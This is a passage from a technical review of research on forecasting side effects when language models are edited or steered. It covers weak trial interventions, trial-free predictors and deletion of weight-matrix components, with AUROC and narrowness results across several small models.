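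These results don't yet show that the gains come from predicting the neighbours. Liu and colleagues' edits also carried over to fewer paraphrases, so part of their gain may come from narrower or weaker edits. When Huang and colleagues removed their penalty, they removed both the general limit on the size of the change and the extra weight for similar keys, and either could account for the loss.

Baser and colleagues propose protecting the groups of facts in their graphs during editing, but they didn't build this into an editor. A direct test would run one editor three times for each edit, protecting a different set of the same size each time: the facts with the highest CLaRE scores, facts with the same relation, and random facts. It would compare the damage to facts outside all three sets, at equal success on the edited fact and its paraphrases.

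## A weak trial intervention as a forecast

Similarity scores forecast damage without changing the model. Another option is to make a very small change, measure its effects, and use them to predict what a larger change will do. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared such weak trials with forecasts based on localisation. They steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it ran, rather than editing its weights, so their results apply to weight edits only by analogy.

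### Steering 3,000 records

The researchers turned 3,000 questions from nine public datasets into records, each with a right answer, a wrong answer and three kinds of test prompt. One chemistry record is about how long a sample takes to lose most of its polarisation:

- Target prompts ask for that time (72.0 seconds, with 56.6 as the wrong answer).
- Neighbour prompts ask about something closely related, such as the relaxation time in the same experiment.
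- Capability prompts test unrelated knowledge, such as Newton's first law.

For every prompt, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They then steered the model at one layer by changing its activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should favour the right answer, and a negative one should suppress it. They built a separate direction for each record from statements containing the right answer and statements containing the wrong one. The simplest method takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Another, called RFM/AGOP, fits a classifier to the groups and uses the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

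Jing and colleagues used random directions as the control, as in the localisation studies that compare circuits with random sets. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the responses to these directions. A target effect is a shift in the target margin of more than 0.175 in the intended direction. Damage is a fall of more than 0.157 in the neighbour margin or more than 0.125 in the capability margin. A clean effect is a target effect without damage at the same strength.

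The main experiment used layers 7 and 11 of Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows how often each outcome occurred at layer 7 for at least one of the strengths ±0.25 and ±0.5.

| Direction | Target effect | Clean effect | Neighbour damage | Capability damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Difference of averages | 12.8% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| RFM/AGOP | 13.1% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

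The best direction produced a clean effect in 12.3 per cent of cases, 3.4 percentage points more than random directions (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 4.8). Random directions also produced some clean effects because about one random response in 20 passes the thresholds for an effect. Damage was about equally common with both kinds of direction.

The direction learned by RFM/AGOP moved the target more often than a random direction did, but its effects were no more likely to be clean. With either direction, about 94 per cent of the cases with a target effect also had a clean effect.

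### Predicting the stronger intervention

Jing and colleagues next tried to predict the outcomes at ±0.25 and ±0.5 from several kinds of information:

- basic information, meaning the margins before steering, the layer, the method used to build the direction, and the source of the question
- static localisation, which covers how well the layer's activations separate right from wrong statements, a saliency score, and how far different methods agree on the direction
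- the weak trial, meaning the changes in the target, neighbour and capability margins at strengths of ±0.1.

The forecasts' score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two cases with damage have forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4, and three cases without damage have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The damaged case has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. As with localisation precision, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

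The next table shows the AUROC averaged over eight outcomes, including target effects, clean effects and both kinds of damage. The columns differ in what the researchers held out of the forecasts' training data.

| Information | New records | New datasets | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| Basic and static localisation | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| Basic and weak trial | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.838 |

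The researchers repeated the test on 500 of the records with three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Ministral-3-3B. Adding static localisation changed the average AUROC by only -0.001, 0.013 and 0.022, respectively. Adding the weak trial then raised it by 0.16 to 0.22. With all the information included, the averages were 0.828, 0.805 and 0.801.

For damage alone, the forecasts without a trial were close to guessing:

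| Outcome and model | Basic | With static localisation | With weak trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour damage, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Neighbour damage, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.488 | 0.483 | 0.772 |
| Neighbour damage, Ministral-3-3B | 0.556 | 0.564 | 0.820 |
| Capability damage, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.822 |
| Capability damage, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.819 |
| Capability damage, Ministral-3-3B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.834 |

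This agrees with the GPT-J regression, in which tracing effects hardly predicted damage to similar subjects. But the static features don't include a tracing effect or any measure of how concentrated a behaviour is across layers, so the experiment doesn't settle the narrowness question.

### A trial that resembles its outcome

The weak trial has a large advantage because it uses the same direction, layer and prompts as the intervention whose outcome it predicts, and differs only in strength. If the margin changed in proportion to the strength, multiplying the change at 0.1 by five would give the change at 0.5. A neighbour margin that fell by 0.032 at 0.1 would then fall by 0.16 at 0.5 and cross the damage threshold.

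The results for damage come close to this. Jing and colleagues compared their full forecast with a single number from the trial, the response that matches each outcome:

| Outcome | How often it occurred | AUROC, single response | AUROC, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour damage | 7.9% | 0.840 | 0.858 |
| Capability damage | 7.8% | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| Target effect | 11.1% | 0.708 | 0.815 |
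| Clean effect | 10.5% | 0.651 | 0.810 |

The fall in the neighbour margin under a weak trial intervention is almost enough on its own to forecast neighbour damage. Combining several responses helps more in forecasting clean effects, because these depend on the target and both kinds of damage.

Such a trial can't predict damage on untested prompts. It also saves few runs when there are only a few strengths to consider, since two weak runs replace just four stronger ones, but it saves more when there are many. In a test on 100 new records, the researchers used the trial to choose a strength or decide not to steer. This took about 2.6 runs per case, compared with 26 for trying every strength. Compared with always steering at strength 1, it reduced neighbour damage from 6.0 to 1.8 per cent when suppressing answers and from 5.2 to 2.2 per cent when favouring them. Part of the reduction came from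 not steering in 45 and 39 per cent of cases, respectively. Skipping that many cases at random would have left damage at about 3.3 and 3.2 per cent, so the forecasts also contributed to the reduction.

Because the outcomes are rare, even a predictor with a good AUROC produces many false alarms. Jing and colleagues also report average precision. For each true case, they take the share of cases ranked at least as high that are true, then average these shares. On new records, average precision rose from 0.14 with basic information to 0.33 with the weak trial, so on average about two thirds of the cases ranked at least as high as a true one were false alarms.

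The effects are also small. For one-token answers, a margin shift of 0.175 moves the odds between the two answers from 60:40 to about 64:36. When the models wrote freely, steering often changed the text but seldom corrected it. In Qwen3-1.7B, no learned direction corrected a wrong target answer. In Qwen3.5-2B, under stronger steering, the three learned directions together corrected seven answers and made ten correct ones wrong. All three models have only 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

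In a small additional test, Jing and colleagues used information from steering to predict the results of ROME edits. They describe the transfer as weak and dependent on the outcome, and they don't treat a direction that steers well as a sign that a weight edit will work.

A weakened weight edit would be a closer analogue. Multiplying ROME's update by 0.2 reduces the change in the edited layer's output to a fifth for every key, so at that layer the trial would provide no information beyond the spill-over formula. It could still show which disturbances later layers amplify and which they cancel, which the formula can't.

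### Forecasts without a trial

Other studies of steering have predicted side effects from the unsteered model more successfully than Jing and colleagues did with static localisation. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour, such as conciseness, affects 66 others. To forecast these effects, they learned from ordinary text how a change at one layer carries over to a later one, then used probes at the later layer to estimate the effect on each behaviour. Among the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast direction was right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

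They also ran the steering and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects for newly steered behaviours.

| Model | Forecast without steering | Probes applied after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.354 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.393 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.343 |

Running the intervention helped in only one of the three models. Jing and colleagues' trial may therefore have predicted so well mainly because it measured the outcome itself on a smaller scale, and less because it involved an intervention.

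Ong and colleagues also found that similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, but side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. CLaRE's similarity score is also symmetric.

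Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered along features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Statistics computed before steering predicted how many other features changed in a later layer, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 in four models. The most useful statistic in GPT-2 small was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits.

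These statistics describe what else a direction affects, whereas the localisation features that failed in Jing and colleagues' study describe how the model represents one answer. We would expect this difference from the spill-over formula for ROME, which depends on how keys overlap.

The first few tokens generated under a full-strength intervention can also give an early signal. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used the activations during those tokens to predict whether the complete text would show too little of the intended concept, the right amount, or so much that it no longer answered the prompt coherently. For concepts not used in training, the predictor scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the three outcomes. The forecast applies to freely written text and doesn't cover damage to other facts.

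### Deleting parts of a weight matrix

Work on parameter decomposition comes closer to the original question because it changes weights and scores how far the effects spread. It splits a weight matrix $W$ into many simple components:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component responds to one input pattern $v_c$ and writes one output $u_c$, like the key and value of a rank-one edit. The components are trained with the aim that only a few matter on any given input. If this works, one could edit the few that matter for a behaviour without disturbing the rest.

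Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied their version, called VPD, to a model with 67 million parameters. They found a component that responds to the first character of emoticons, and replaced its output with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They also trained a small addition to the same matrix to do this while keeping other predictions unchanged. With 947 training examples, the trained addition gave a better trade-off between success and side effects than the hand-made edit, both on nearby tokens and on text in general. With only ten examples, it was better on nearby tokens but worse on text in general. They call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated components, but even on this task editing a single well-chosen component was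 not the narrowest option.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tied each component to a feature of the model's activations. They tested their method, ASPD, on one matrix in each of three models:

1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, and choose one or more of its features as targets.
2. Estimate how strongly each component affects the targets, and select the top few.
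3. Subtract the selected components from the matrix.
4. Run the model on a million tokens, and measure how much every feature changes wherever a target feature is normally active.

They then computed the share of the total change that fell on the targets:

$$\frac{\text{change in target features}}{\text{change in target features} + \text{change in all other features}}$$

The paper calls this share "localization", but it measures how narrow the edit is. Because components differ in strength between methods, the researchers also divided the share by the one they got after deleting the same number of random components. For example, if the targets account for 2 of 40 units of change, the share is 0.05. If they account for 0.3 of 40 units after a random deletion, the share is 0.0075 and the ratio is 6.7.

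The table gives the ratios for single targets before the slash and for sets of up to 50 after it. The transcoder variant is a simpler method from the same paper.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 11.1 |
| Transcoder variant | 3.0 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |

In all three models, deleting selected ASPD components had more narrowly targeted effects than deleting random ones. This is a positive answer to a version of the confinement question that asks about components instead of individual weights. VPD did no better than random deletion, but its training may have failed, since its components in the two larger models were about as hard to interpret as chance would predict.

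The ratios make the edits look narrower than they were. In Qwen3 8B, the share for ASPD was only 0.053 with single targets and 0.044 with sets, so about 95 per cent of the measured change fell on other features. For single targets, the transcoder variant had almost the same share (0.050) but a much lower ratio (2.5, compared with 6.7 for ASPD). Dividing share by ratio suggests that random deletions had a share of about 0.008 with ASPD and 0.020 with the transcoder variant, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the ratios.

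The test covers only features at the output of the edited matrix, so it doesn't show whether later layers amplify the change or whether any answers become wrong. It also excludes text where the target features are inactive, so an edit could do damage there without lowering its score.

Cao and colleagues did not compare targets that depend on a few components with targets that depend on many, but their method produces the numbers needed to do so. The estimated effects in step 2 would show how concentrated each target's dependence is, and the share of change that falls on the target would show how narrow its edit was. Correlating the two across targets, with the amount of change in the target held equal, would test whether concentration predicts narrower edits.
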